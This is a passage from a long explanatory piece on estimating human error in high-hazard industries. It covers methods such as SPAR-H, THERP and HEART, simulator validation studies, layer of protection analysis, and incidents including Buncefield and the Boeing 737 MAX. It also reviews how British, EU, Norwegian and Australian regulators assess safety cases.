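Later methods mostly try to make the analysis quicker or to base it on better psychology. SPAR-H, which the NRC published in 2005, has two base error probabilities, 0.01 for diagnosing a problem and 0.001 for carrying out an action, and eight factors that adjust them. Bell and Holroyd describe it as based on HEART and suitable where a detailed assessment isn't necessary. Before any adjustment, SPAR-H would give an error probability of about 0.011 for the response to the tank's alarm, nearly four times HEART's base probability.

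SPAR-H gives analysts little guidance on how to study the task before they rate the factors. Petro-HRA, a 2017 guideline from Norway's Institute for Energy Technology, adapts SPAR-H to the oil and gas industry and adds instructions for describing the scenario, analysing the task and identifying errors.

Older methods assess dependence by what two actions have in common, such as the same crew or the same room. According to the NRC, analysts using its newest method, the Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS), instead ask how the first failure changes the situation for the second action, which kinds of mental failure it makes more likely, and which performance influencing factors it affects. In the tank example, a missed alarm would leave the operator with less time and a fuller tank, but perhaps also a second alarm that is harder to ignore. The NRC has also published the data behind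 the method, including tables on combined factors, dependence and recovery.

### Testing the methods against known answers and real crews

In a study reported in 1997, Barry Kirwan and colleagues independently tested HEART, THERP and JHEDI, a fast screening method from the British nuclear industry. According to Bell and Holroyd, all three methods were reasonably accurate and none did better than the others. If so, the extra work THERP requires didn't make its estimates more accurate.

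A much larger test, NRC's *The International HRA Empirical Study*, published in 2014, compared predictions by 13 teams of analysts with what 14 licensed crews did in a simulator at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway. The crews faced two kinds of emergency, each in a simple and a complicated version, without knowing in advance what would happen. The analysts predicted how likely the crews were to fail at particular actions. The staff who recorded the crews' performance didn't see the predictions, and the group that assessed the predictions saw the crews' results only after reviewing the analyses.

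In one emergency, a tube broke in a steam generator, the heat exchanger in which water from the reactor boils a separate supply of water. In the simple version, all 14 crews identified and isolated the damaged generator. In the complicated version, some radiation readings had failed, and 7 of the 14 crews did not do so as required. In the other emergency, the steam generators lost their water supply. When two of the three level readings were also wrong, 7 of the 10 crews whose results NRC could use failed to start emergency cooling before the generators boiled dry. Some crews had the level trends in front of them but were so absorbed in the written procedure for restoring the water that they noticed nothing odd.

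Even after the NRC left out the highest and lowest predictions for each action, the rest typically differed by a factor of about 10 for the lost water supply and up to 100 for the broken tube. At a factor of 100, one team might predict that a crew would fail once in ten attempts and another once in a thousand, from the same detailed description. No method gave consistently high or low predictions, so regulators can't make an assessment cautious simply by requiring a particular method.

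Many teams also underestimated the error probabilities for the hardest actions, which a safety case most needs to get right. Some assumed that diagnosis was over once the crew was in the right procedure. Others described the difficulties well but did not account for them in the probability they assigned. Taylor (2014), writing from the Halden project in *Improving Scenario Analysis for HRA*, also stresses how hard it is for analysts to foresee how a scenario will unfold and where the operators will struggle.

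The study provided much less information about easy actions. If none of 14 crews fails, the true failure probability could plausibly lie anywhere between 0.0001 and 0.13, so almost any prediction fits the result.

The study also tested dependence. The 7 crews that started cooling too late to save the steam generators had a second chance to start it before the reactor core was damaged, and all 7 succeeded. Most analysts had used a THERP-based model in which a first failure makes the next one more likely, and their predictions were too pessimistic. NRC concludes that analysts should also consider the new information crews receive as an emergency develops. This is a good argument against applying the formulas mechanically, although seven successes are few, since seven crews that each had a one in five chance of failing would still all succeed about a fifth of the time.

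The same optimism is not justified for the supervisor and the trip bypass. The crews got new readings and instructions after their first failure, but a supervisor who looks at the same switch a few minutes after the technician gets no new information unless the company has designed the check to provide it.

### How far analysts with the same method disagree

Almost every method in the international study was used by only one team, so the spread could have come from the methods or from the people using them. *Lessons Learned from the US HRA Empirical Study* (Liao, Forester and colleagues, 2014) describes a follow-up designed to separate the two. Nine teams predicted how four crews from an American nuclear plant would perform on the plant's training simulator. Two teams used SPAR-H, two used ASEP, two used ATHEANA (a more narrative method), and two used a set of methods from the US electricity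 industry. The ninth used a hybrid.

For most actions, teams using the same method produced estimates within about a factor of 10 of each other, though the SPAR-H teams agreed less well than the others. Liao and colleagues considered this agreement better than they had expected from the earlier study. This time the analysts could visit the plant and interview its staff, and several had learned from taking part before. Even with this agreement, one team could estimate that an operator fails once in 100 alarms and another that the operator fails once in 10.

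Much of the disagreement arose because the methods leave analysts to decide how finely to divide the task, which steps to include in the timeline, whether to count recovery and how severe each factor was. In methods that derive the probability from the time available, a small change in the estimated time can greatly change the result. Some analysts relied too heavily on what trainers told them, which sometimes made their results worse. All the teams ranked the same action as the easiest, but their probabilities for it differed widely, apparently because the field has no agreed figure for how often people fail when conditions are good.

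A more thorough study of the task tended to give analysts a better understanding of the scenario, but Liao and colleagues found that it did not always improve their estimates, because the methods gave too little help in turning that understanding into a probability.

### New data and digital control rooms

Simulators are the most promising source of better numbers, because researchers can make rare emergencies happen as often as they like. *Informing HRA by Empirical Data* (Bye, 2018) raised the possibility that simulator data might one day replace the methods altogether, but that hasn't happened. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making*, still list scarce data and reliance on expert judgement among the main limits on progress. They expect much from combining models of human thinking with artificial intelligence, but say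 this would first need richer data and rigorous validation.

Collecting errors is difficult even in a simulator. The database behind Yang and Park's work covers 36 professional operators and 36 students on two simplified simulators. They used the students because the professionals hardly ever made mistakes on such simple equipment. The errors researchers can easily collect therefore come from people unlike the operators in a safety case.

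Digital control rooms add another problem, because many older figures and rules come from rooms with fixed panels. Analysts using THERP treat two actions in the same place as more dependent than actions in different places. That made sense when operators had to walk between panels, but an operator at a computer workstation may do everything from one chair. Bye listed the comparison of digital and analogue systems among the basic questions for simulator studies.

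Yang and Park's results suggest one way to adapt the rule. Their estimate of the share a was about 26 percentage points lower when the two actions used different areas of the screen, such as the windows for two different plant systems, but about 28 points higher when the actions called for different kinds of thinking. They suggest that a diagnosis followed by an action may be one continuous task, so someone who gets the first part wrong will also get the second part wrong. The six factors they tested explain only a little over a third of the variation, so these figures are better treated as leads than as values to put in a safety case.

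### Whether the numbers are worth having

Some engineers regard these estimates as falsely precise. An estimate of 0.018 looks like a measurement, yet another competent analyst could easily arrive at 0.1. A THERP analysis of workers connecting emergency ventilation to waste tanks after an earthquake gave a failure probability of 4.2 in a million, which nobody could check without hundreds of thousands of attempts. Critics also say the early methods neglect context. Bell and Holroyd report the common complaint that these methods overlook organisational causes and errors in which people do something wrong rather than leave something out. Most predictions of how the Halden crews would perform on their second chance were too pessimistic, which suggests analysts can also underrate people's ability to recover from a first failure.

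Defenders reply that the numbers are mainly for comparing options, and that comparisons can survive large errors. The tank shows how. If an automatic stop on the transfer removed all the time pressure from the alarm response, HEART's estimate would fall from 0.018 to 0.006. If the true base rate were ten times higher, it would fall from 0.18 to 0.06. The improvement is a factor of three either way, because the error in the base rate cancels out. Training the new operator until inexperience no longer mattered would only halve the estimate. A company with money for one of these changes learns something useful even if it believes neither probability. (It does have to believe the multipliers and the shares, which don't cancel.)

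The simulator studies partly support this defence. In the international study, the predictions taken together put the four hardest broken-tube actions in the right order, but many individual teams did not rank the actions correctly. Some gave very easy and very hard actions probabilities that differed by less than a factor of 10. In the US study, most teams ranked the actions correctly apart from the two hardest, but there were only four actions to rank. So it seems reasonable to trust a ranking when the estimates are far apart, and to put little weight on the order of two tasks whose estimates are close.

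The defence also fails when a company compares a person with a piece of hardware or with a fixed limit, because the errors no longer cancel. If the tank's 0.018 could be wrong by a factor of 10 in either direction, the true value might be anywhere from about 0.002 to 0.18. That range includes 0.1, the usual limit in process safety for a response to an alarm. A regulator would learn more by asking the company to repeat the calculation with a different task type, a larger share for time pressure and a higher level of dependence. If the tank is acceptably safe only under the most favourable choices, the company has to justify those choices with evidence from the control room.

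## When an operator's response counts as a safeguard

The usual limit of 0.1 for an alarm response applies in layer of protection analysis (LOPA), a simple calculation that process companies use to decide whether a hazard has enough safeguards. The analyst takes one accident scenario, estimates how often something will start it, and multiplies that frequency by each safeguard's probability of failure. A safeguard counts as a layer of protection only if it can stop the accident sequence by itself, independently of the cause and of the other safeguards. If the resulting frequency is above the company's target, it needs to add another layer or make an existing one more reliable.

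Suppose the operator of the invented tank fails to stop the transfer in time once in 1,000 fills. With 100 fills a year, the level passes the normal limit 100 × 0.001 = 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years. If the response to the alarm fails one time in ten, the level gets past the alarm 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 times a year. If the trip then fails one time in 100, the tank overflows 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 times a year, or once in 10,000 years.

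An error in any of these figures directly affects the answer. *A Discussion of Some Common Pitfalls* (Chambers and Pearson, 2011), an account of LOPA studies sent to the British regulators, reports that HSE's human factors experts consider 0.001 a very low error rate for an operator and want strong evidence for it. If the true rate were 0.01, the tank would overflow once in 1,000 years.

### The conditions for credit

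The Process Safety Leadership Group's *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009) gives detailed British rules. Regulators and industry wrote it together after a petrol tank overflowed at the Buncefield depot. It requires a layer of protection to be effective, independent and auditable.

To be effective, a protection layer that relies on an operator has to detect the problem, determine what to do and stop the accident in time. A high-level alarm does none of this alone, so the layer also includes the sensor, the operator, any radio link and the valve or pump that ends the transfer. The operator has to notice the alarm, diagnose the problem, plan a response and carry it out before it is too late to prevent the accident.

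The operator of the invented tank has 15 minutes to respond, which is plenty if there is a stop button beside the alarm display. Without that button, the operator might take two minutes to pick out the alarm, three to decide that it is genuine and two to reach a colleague by radio, and the colleague might need seven minutes to walk to the valve and close it. That leaves one minute to spare, and a single unanswered radio call could take that long.

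The Process Safety Leadership Group tells analysts to consider the worst case, including new operators and experienced ones who have never seen this particular alarm. On a well-run site, most experienced operators may never have seen it, so the company has to drill the response. Analysts should also be cautious about giving the response any credit if the operator may need to ask a supervisor before acting. In one of the group's worked examples, a company timed its emergency exercises and then allowed ten minutes for the response at every tank. The level in the example tank would rise 0.4 metres in that time, so the company set the alarm 0.4 metres below the overfill level.

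Independence means that the layer can't depend on anything that has already failed. If the level gauge is stuck, an alarm driven by that gauge can't be relied on. If a valve has jammed open, the operator can't stop the flow by closing it.

Auditing a sensor means giving it regular functional tests. For people, the group asks for observed exercises and some equivalent of those tests. A written procedure gets no credit on its own because it can't detect a high level or close a valve. A colleague's check gets credit only if a procedure requires it and the checker can notice what the first person missed. If the operator tells the checker which valve to look at, the checker may correctly confirm that it is closed without realising that it is the wrong valve.

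### Why the credit usually stops at 0.1

BS EN 61511, the standard for automatic safety systems in the process industry, sets the limit. If an alarm function doesn't meet the standard's requirements for a safety system, a company can't claim a failure probability below 0.1 for it. HEART gave 0.018 for the operator's response to the tank's alarm, but the company still has to use 0.1. Chambers, Wilday and Turner (2009), in *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill*, confirm that the limit applies even when a detailed analysis gives a lower result.

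The HEART figure for a well-trained operator covers only the person, but the layer works only if the hardware works too. One company in the review assumed that each fails one time in ten, so the layer fails with probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19. Replacing the operator's 0.1 with 0.018 would only reduce this to about 0.12.

People also vary more than equipment does. Chambers and Pearson point out that an operator's reliability can change from hour to hour, so a long-term average may be a poor guide to a given night.

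A company can claim a failure probability below 0.1 if it builds the whole alarm function to the standard and has a specialist assess each part of the operator's task. The standard sorts safety systems into integrity levels, with level 1 covering failure probabilities from 0.1 down to 0.01 and level 2 from 0.01 down to 0.001. The Process Safety Leadership Group supports industry guidance that rules out level 2 or higher for any function that includes an operator's response, even one built and assessed this way.

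The group tells analysts to use a failure probability higher than 0.1 when conditions are unfavourable, such as when the operator is short of time. In the international simulator study, half or more of the licensed crews failed the hardest actions, so 0.1 would have understated their failure probability by a factor of at least five.

### When one operator makes the error and answers the alarm

The calculation for the tank assumed that the alarm response was independent of the error that made it necessary. On many sites, the operator who should have stopped the transfer also hears the alarm. Under the group's simplest rule, the response then gets no credit. The alternative is to have a specialist estimate how likely the operator is to recover from the error. THERP's formula for high dependence raises the chance that the operator also mishandles the alarm from 0.1 to (1 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.55.

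| Who answers the alarm | Chance that the response fails | Overflows a year | About once in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone independent of the error | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 10,000 years |
| The same operator, with high dependence | 0.55 | 0.00055 | 1,800 years |
| The same operator, with no credit | 1 | 0.001 | 1,000 years |

High dependence therefore leaves the alarm response with little value, since it cuts the overflow frequency by less than half.

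The right row depends on the original error. An operator who missed the end of the transfer because he was working elsewhere on the site may not hear the alarm either. One who miscalculated the free space is at the panel, and the alarm gives him new information. He may still dismiss it if he trusts his calculation, like the man in HSE's example who was sure his tank could not be full yet.

### Milford Haven and Buncefield

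On 24 July 1994 an explosion and fires struck the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. According to the Health and Safety Executive's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a control valve was shut while the control system showed it as open. The screens gave operators no overview of the process, there were too many alarms for them to respond effectively, and staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators faced 275 alarms, one every 2.4 seconds.

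Any one of those alarms might have met the conditions for credit if it had sounded alone. But a serious upset sets off many alarms at once and leaves the same few people to deal with them, which an analyst who studies one scenario at a time can easily overlook. One lesson IChemE drew was that a site should limit the total number of alarms to what the operator can monitor, and should document the response each one needs.

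The alarms at Buncefield, a fuel depot north of London, failed in the opposite way, by staying silent. Early on 11 December 2005, a tank was filling with petrol when its level gauge stuck. The gauge showed a steady level while the petrol kept rising, so it didn't trigger the alarms that relied on it. A separate high-level switch should have stopped the flow, but it didn't work because nobody had fitted the padlock needed to hold its test lever in the right position. Petrol overflowed for about 26 minutes before the vapour cloud ignited, according to Chambers and Pearson. Nobody died in the explosion, "perhaps fortuitously", according to the Major Incident Investigation Board.

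The gauge's alarm could not sound once the gauge stuck, so an analyst who counted the operators' response to it as a safeguard against a stuck gauge would have been wrong. Training the operators to respond faster would have made no difference. According to UKOPA (2008), an association of British pipeline operators, the investigators recommended that such sites fit automatic overfill protection that is physically and electrically separate from the gauge. Companies then had to work out how reliable this protection needed to be, and the regulators proposed layer of protection analysis (LOPA) as the common method.

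### What the reviewers found

HSE gave its laboratory 15 of the resulting studies, and Chambers and colleagues reviewed seven of them in detail. At 11 of the 15 sites, both layers of protection relied on an operator responding to an alarm, first the gauge's high-level alarm and then a separate alarm set higher. Only four sites had a trip that closed the valve automatically. If each response has a 0.1 probability of failure and the two are independent, both would fail one time in 100. If one operator answers both alarms, high dependence between the responses raises that probability to 0.1 × 0.55 = 0.055, or about one time in 18.

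The companies usually took a failure probability of 0.1 for the operator from a table in the standard, without evidence from their own sites. Many also failed to show that their layers of protection were independent, since the same level sensor or controller often appeared in more than one. One company listed the failure of its gauge as a cause of overfilling, then counted an operator's response to the same gauge's alarm as a safeguard. It also divided its risk estimate by five for staff training, a reduction the reviewers said it should remove.

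Two of the studies gave very different estimates of how often people misjudge the space in a tank. One company assumed that the person measuring the level would err once in 1,000 fills and that the operator confirming it would also err once in 1,000, and multiplied the two to get one in a million. Another used HEART, adjusted for conditions at its own site, and estimated that staff would miscalculate the space about once in 21 fills, or about nine times a year at 192 fills a year. The tasks were not identical, but the estimates differ by a factor of nearly 50,000. The first company concluded that its existing alarms and manual shutdown were sufficient, but the reviewers thought its starting frequencies were too low.

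Most of the studies needed significant improvement, and only one tested how much its conclusion depended on its assumptions. Even so, 11 of the 15 recommended a more reliable protection system, usually one that closed the valve automatically. Chambers and colleagues judged this a good position given the problems with the studies. They worked only from documents the companies supplied, so they could not say whether a poorly justified figure was also wrong.

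A second review followed the 2009 guidance, when the regulators asked all 50 British sites with tanks of this kind for studies. Companies had to list who took part, and none listed a human factors specialist. Chambers and Pearson again found two operators' error rates of 0.001 multiplied to give one in a million. Some analysts who used HEART picked a base rate but left out every condition that would have raised it. One engineer's only justification for his company's error probabilities was that it had always used them. The supporting evidence had improved since the earlier studies. Chambers and Pearson don't say how many studies had each fault, so their review is better evidence of the kinds of mistakes companies make than of how common those mistakes are.

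### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aircraft designers also count on people to respond when equipment fails. The Boeing 737 MAX had new flight-control software called MCAS, which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. A false sensor reading could activate it when the aircraft was flying normally. According to the aviation magazine Flying, Boeing assumed pilots would easily recognise such a fault as runaway trim, a familiar emergency in which the stabiliser moves when it should not. Pilots already had a procedure for runaway trim, which included switching off the stabiliser's electric motor, so Boeing left MCAS out of their training.

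A Lion Air MAX crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, killing everyone aboard both aircraft. In each case, a sensor that measures the wing's angle to the airflow gave a false reading, which activated MCAS and set off warnings. The captain's control column shook as if the aircraft were about to stall, and the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit disagreed.

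Boeing had tested pilots' response in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would. It had not simulated the false sensor reading that could cause this movement, so the pilots in the tests did not face the other warnings that came with such a reading. The tests were therefore evidence that pilots could handle the stabiliser movement when it was the only problem, whereas the crews in the accidents had to identify it among several apparent problems.

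In *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the crews had not responded as Boeing's hazard assessments assumed they would. It also found that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft, let manufacturers make such assumptions without clear guidance on how to account for several alerts at once.

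The day before the Lion Air crash, a crew flying the same aircraft met the same fault, switched off the stabiliser's motor and landed safely, so the right response was possible. But a safety assessment must estimate how often ordinary crews will respond correctly, and one success in three encounters is far too low a rate for a design that relies on them. AVweb's *NTSB Addresses Unexpected Pilot Behavior, Multiple Alarms* notes that the NTSB's report does not analyse what the accident pilots did, so the report doesn't settle how much their performance contributed. Clint Balog, an independent expert, told the Daily Herald that better testing could account for differences in pilots' skill and experience.

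The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It wanted Boeing to reassess the MAX, taking into account every alert a failure could produce, and to change the design, procedures or training where pilots might not act as assumed. It asked for the same work on other airliners. It also called for "robust tools and methods" to check assumptions about pilots, and wanted the FAA to write those tools and methods into its rules and guidance (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2019). The remaining recommendations included clearer failure indications in the cockpit.

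The FAA allowed the MAX to fly again in November 2020. By then Boeing had changed MCAS to compare two sensors instead of relying on one and to activate only once per trigger, and the FAA required simulator training for pilots. This followed the hierarchy of controls because the redesign made the emergency less likely and easier to survive before anyone relied on better training.

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which directed the FAA to require a new safety assessment when a manufacturer makes a significant change to an existing airliner design. The assessment must use realistic pilot response times and consider how a failure affects the whole aircraft, and the manufacturer must give the FAA the assumptions behind it. The Act also barred the FAA from certifying airliners after the end of 2022 unless they had an alerting system that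 helps crews decide which problem to deal with first. In December 2022 Congress exempted two further versions of the MAX that were still awaiting certification without such a system, on condition that the MAX fleet received other improvements, including a way for pilots to turn off a false stall warning.

The requirement for realistic response times addresses the central weakness in Boeing's assessment, but a manufacturer still needs evidence of what is realistic.

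### Testing the assumed response

Boeing's tests did not include the real combination of signals, and many of the tank studies did not test the operators at all. Before counting a response as a safeguard, a regulator can ask whether the company has shown that typical operators can carry it out in the time available, with the signals they would really get. For the hypothetical tank, that means unannounced drills on every shift, including nights, with new staff taking part. Each drill should include the other alarms that would sound in the same upset, and it should be timed until the flow stops, not until someone acknowledges the alarm.

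Drills can support a claimed failure probability of 0.1, but hardly anything better. If operators failed one time in ten, they would have less than a 5% chance of completing 29 drills without a failure, so 29 consecutive successes are fairly strong evidence that the true rate is below 0.1. A site with five shifts could run that many drills in about a year and a half by testing each shift every three months. Supporting HEART's 0.018 would take 165 consecutive successes, and supporting 0.01 would take 299, or about 15 years of drills at that pace.

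These numbers are valid only if people behave in a drill as they would in a real emergency, but operators who suspect a drill may be more alert than usual. Every drill must also succeed. If one fails, the site needs 46 drills instead of 29 to support 0.1, and it should find out why that operator didn't stop the flow in time.

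## Regimes in which the company must make the case

The law a company operates under determines how much of this evidence it has to produce and who checks it. In Britain, the EU and Australia, companies that run high-hazard sites have to persuade a regulator that they have controlled their risks. The laws rarely mention human error, so most of the detailed expectations come from guidance that regulators write for their own inspectors.

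### What British law requires of chemical sites

The *Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015* (COMAH) apply to every site that holds more than set quantities of dangerous substances. The company must take "all measures necessary" to prevent major accidents and limit their consequences, and must demonstrate to the regulator that it has done so. HSE and the environmental regulator enforce COMAH jointly as the "competent authority". At nuclear sites, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) takes HSE's place. According to *Control of Major Accident Hazards (COMAH) offences*, a government policy paper updated in April 2026, HSE or ONR normally leads on people's health and safety.

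Lower-tier sites, which hold smaller quantities, need a written accident prevention policy and a management system to carry it out. Upper-tier sites also need a safety report, in which the company describes possible major accidents and what might trigger them. The company must also show that it has designed, operated and maintained the plant with adequate safety and reliability.

The requirements about people are spread across the schedules. The management system has to cover training, the roles of staff, the involvement of employees and contractors, alarm management, and procedures for operation and maintenance. The report's list of possible triggers has to include "operational causes". Neither schedule mentions human error or requires numerical estimates. The company must give the probability of each accident "or the conditions under which they might occur", so it could describe how an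 operator might overfill the invented tank without estimating how often this would happen.

Human error falls under the general duty. The COMAH Competent Authority's *Inspecting Human Factors at COMAH Establishments* (2016) tells inspectors that a company relying on people as part of the necessary measures should treat their reliability as rigorously as it treats engineering. This is the regulator's interpretation, but it is hard to dispute. If the response to the tank's alarm is one of the measures that prevent an overflow, the company can't demonstrate that it has taken all measures necessary without showing that the response works.

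### How the regulator assesses a safety report

The authority examines each safety report and sends the company its conclusions. A company can't start building or operating a new upper-tier site until it has received them. Unlike offshore, the authority doesn't formally accept the report, but it must prohibit operation if the company's safety measures are "seriously deficient". The company must review its report at least every five years, and sooner after a major accident or before a significant modification. A change to the management system, such as removing a layer of supervisors, can also require a review.

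HSE's *Competent Authority procedures and delivery guides* include human factors criteria for assessors, alongside criteria for mechanical engineering, process safety and other subjects. *Safety report assessment guidance (technical aspects)*, which HSE wrote when COMAH was first introduced, already had a criterion on the design of systems that need human interaction. In other early guidance, HSE told companies to show a real understanding of how human failure can contribute to major accidents and to explain how they had accounted for it in their risk assessment.

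HSE's *Mechanical Engineering Assessment Criteria and Guidance* calls for demonstrations proportionate to the hazard and risks. The 2016 guide applies the same principle to human factors, so a whisky warehouse doesn't need the analysis that a refinery does. But the quantity of chemicals can be a poor measure of the danger. The COMAH Competent Authority warns that small sites where people control batch reactions by hand can be especially vulnerable to human failure, and it strongly advises general inspectors to bring in a specialist at such sites.

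### What inspectors look for

A well-written report may describe a site that works quite differently, so the regulations require inspections that don't depend on the company having submitted a report. Inspectors must check, among other things, that the safety report reflects actual conditions. The 2016 guide gives them six human factors topics:

- managing human performance, which covers risk assessment, accident investigation, and maintenance and testing
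- human factors in process design, including alarms and control rooms
- critical communications, mainly shift handover and permits to work
- the design and management of procedures
- competence management
- organisational factors, such as staffing, fatigue and reorganisation

The first topic lists the success criteria for human reliability work. A company should have a written standard for including human factors in its risk assessments and investigations. It should identify all its critical tasks, rank them, and work through a programme of analyses that represents the full range of its accident scenarios. Each analysis should involve the people who do the task and cover the usual steps, including a walk-through on the plant, guidewords and performance influencing factors. The company should then match its improvements to the types of error it finds and carry them out on a realistic timescale.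 It also needs competent people to lead the analyses, or enough knowledge to judge the work of consultants who do.

The guide uses "human reliability analysis" as another name for critical task analysis. None of the success criteria requires a human error probability.

The authority gives particular weight to maintenance. A company is unlikely to score better than 30 ("broadly compliant"), on a scale from 10 (best) to 60 (worst), until its analyses cover maintenance, inspection and testing and it is making real improvements. For the invented tank, a company that had carefully studied filling and the alarm response but ignored the technician who tests the trip would probably score no better than 30.

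| Score | Rating | How far the company meets the criteria | Inspector's likely response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Exemplary | Meets all of them fully | No further action |
| 20 | Fully compliant | Meets most of them fully | Advice only |
| 30 | Broadly compliant | Falls short on several, perhaps including key ones | Consider legal action to achieve good practice |
| 40 | Poor | Falls short on at least half | Legal action to secure good practice; consider an improvement notice |
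| 50 | Very poor | Falls short on most | Improvement notice very likely |
| 60 | Unacceptable | Meets none | Improvement notice; consider a prohibition notice and prosecution if other layers of protection also have significant failings |

An improvement notice orders a company to put a breach right by a set date, and a prohibition notice stops the activity. The responses are only indicative, because inspectors make the final decision under HSE's general enforcement policy. The descriptions of some scores also overlap. A company that falls short on seven of the nine criteria for human performance fits both 40 and 50, and the main difference is then whether it has any plans to develop expertise in human factors. Inspectors don't score organisational factors, since they usually look at them only after a big change or a worrying finding.

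Several criteria address failures that earlier accidents exposed. Inspectors check whether the company takes extra care at handover when maintenance on critical plant continues into the next shift, as the maintenance on Piper Alpha did. They also expect permit issuers to visit the site at least at the start and end of the job, partly to catch workers who are about to isolate the wrong equipment. Such a visit might have caught the error at Deer Park.

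The guide dates from April 2016, and HSE still listed it in February 2026 with no sign of a replacement.

### What inspectors have found

The authority chose the topics after a 2014 review of dangerous occurrences and leaks, which found that poor operating procedures were the most common underlying cause. The review covered only incidents that began with human or safety management failures, so it doesn't show that procedures cause most chemical accidents. The finding still changed policy, as inspectors had focused on competence management from 2012 to 2015. Several other causes, including poor plant design and poor shift handovers, were also more common in the review than failings in competence management.

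The authority expects companies to base their procedures on how people do the task on the plant. It also expects them to show that they don't rely too heavily on procedures, and to add engineered controls where reasonably practicable.

Anderson, the HSE inspector, wrote in 2003 that most duty-holders did not adequately address human factors. In 2016, the authority still considered lack of expertise a significant barrier. Both judgements rest on inspectors' experience, which may make the industry look worse than it is, since inspectors visit high-hazard sites and poor performers more often, according to HSE's *Understanding COMAH*.

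The assessment of a report can change a plant's design before construction. In 2002, HSE specialists reviewing the pre-construction report for a new British chemical plant identified several areas that needed human factors expertise, and the company brought in consultants. Such problems are probably cheapest to find at this stage, since moving a valve on a drawing costs much less than moving it in the finished plant.

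It is harder to say how often regulators use their stronger powers over human factors alone. The 2016 guide contains no scores for real sites and no count of notices. In Ireland, the Health & Safety Authority's *Guidance to Inspectors on the Assessment of Safety Reports* (2017) distinguishes between a report that needs more information and one so seriously deficient that the inspector should reject it and require a new one, but it does not show how often inspectors do so.

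### Seveso III and the British offshore rules

The Irish and British rules are similar because both implement the EU's Seveso III directive of 2012. COMAH covers everything in the directive except land-use planning, according to HSE's *Control Of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015 (COMAH)*. The phrase "operational causes" and the requirements on training and alarm management come from the directive's annexes, so human error is no more prominent in EU law than in British law. The directive likewise lets companies describe the conditions for an accident instead of giving its probability. Each member state appoints its own authority to examine the reports, so the depth of the human factors review depends largely on national guidance and on whether the authority employs specialists.

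A British offshore company needs the regulator to accept its safety case, and must show that it has identified all major accident hazards and assessed their likelihood and consequences. HSE's *The Offshore Management of Human Factors Inspection Guide* (2021) adds that this evaluation should include an analysis of critical tasks. The guide draws on HSE's principles for assessing offshore safety cases, which treat people both as a key element in safe operation and as a potential cause of major accidents.

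HSE expects qualitative analysis as standard, and a company that also offers error probabilities should base them on a qualitative study. It couldn't simply take from a table an error probability of 0.1 for an operator's response, as many of the fuel storage companies did. HSE also warns that a company can't rely on its existing procedures alone to find its critical tasks.

Before a visit, inspectors may ask for the company's task analyses, training records, staffing studies and alarm data. In a sample agenda, they check one or two critical tasks in detail, first in the office and then on the installation, where someone walks them through the work. They also look at records of working hours and talk to staff in critical roles about fatigue. This covers only a few tasks, but it tests whether the analysis matches the job. HSE's human factors team should advise any inspector who is considering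 enforcement because a company never analysed a critical task.

### The British nuclear regulator

British nuclear sites need a licence, and the licence conditions require safety cases but do not specify how to analyse human error. The detail is in ONR's *Safety Assessment Principles* (2014), which guide its inspectors but are not law. Twelve of the principles concern human factors, including task analysis, displays, procedures, staffing, human reliability analysis and the division of safety actions between people and machines.

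Nuclear safety cases rely much more on numbers than those for chemical sites. ONR expects a probabilistic analysis of the whole plant that includes human errors alongside equipment failures, and its own human factors specialists examine the work. It also expects that when a fault develops quickly, typically in less than about 30 minutes, safety systems will start automatically and need no human intervention. The 15-minute alarm on the invented tank falls within that time, so a nuclear inspector would first ask why the tank relied on an operator at all.

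A weak human factors case can hold up a reactor design. In December 2011, ONR gave Westinghouse's AP1000 only interim acceptance, with 51 issues outstanding, including the completeness of the human factors safety case. Westinghouse suspended the assessment for commercial reasons, resumed it in 2014 and received final acceptance in March 2017. Human factors can't explain the whole delay, since 50 other issues were also open, but Westinghouse had to resolve that issue before ONR would give final acceptance.

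### Norway and Australia

Norway's offshore law is unusual because it refers explicitly to human error. The facilities regulations require companies to design installations and equipment to limit the possibility of human error. Norway has no close equivalent of the British safety case. Companies need consent for certain activities, but they remain responsible for the risk analyses, and the regulator, now called the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority, audits their work. The analyses are usually numerical. For example, an accidental load expected more than once in 10,000 years must not disable a main safety function. The regulations don't prescribe human error probabilities, but companies can include human error in the calculation by using Petro-HRA, the Norwegian adaptation of SPAR-H.

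Australia's regime is closer to the British offshore model. NOPSEMA, the offshore regulator, must accept a company's safety case before the facility can operate, and its own staff assess the case and inspect the facility. The company must assess the likelihood and consequences of major accidents and demonstrate that it consulted the workforce when it prepared the case. These legal requirements don't single out human error, but in its guidance NOPSEMA asks companies to reduce the risk from human error as far as reasonably practicable, without demanding a probability for each task.

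Consulting the workforce makes it more likely that someone who does the job will read the company's claims about it, but it doesn't ensure that managers will act on what the workers say.

### The Nimrod Review

The best-known criticism of safety cases followed the loss of an RAF Nimrod aircraft, which caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, soon after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. The fire probably started when fuel reached a very hot pipe. BAE Systems had prepared the aircraft's safety case for the Ministry of Defence, with the defence technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser.

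Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a careful safety case would have found the fire risk and prevented the loss. He blamed all three organisations. BAE Systems presented its work as complete without making clear to its customer that it had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified". The work was poor because those involved generally believed that the Nimrod was safe anyway, since it had flown for more than 30 years, and they treated the safety case as a way to document that belief.

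Companies make the same argument about people when they point out that their experienced operators have never had an accident. The arithmetic for drills applies here too. If the invented tank's alarm had sounded once a year for 30 years and operators had responded correctly every time, the record would support a failure probability below 0.1 but not below 0.01. It would support the 0.1 figure only if the staff, control room and workload had stayed the same.

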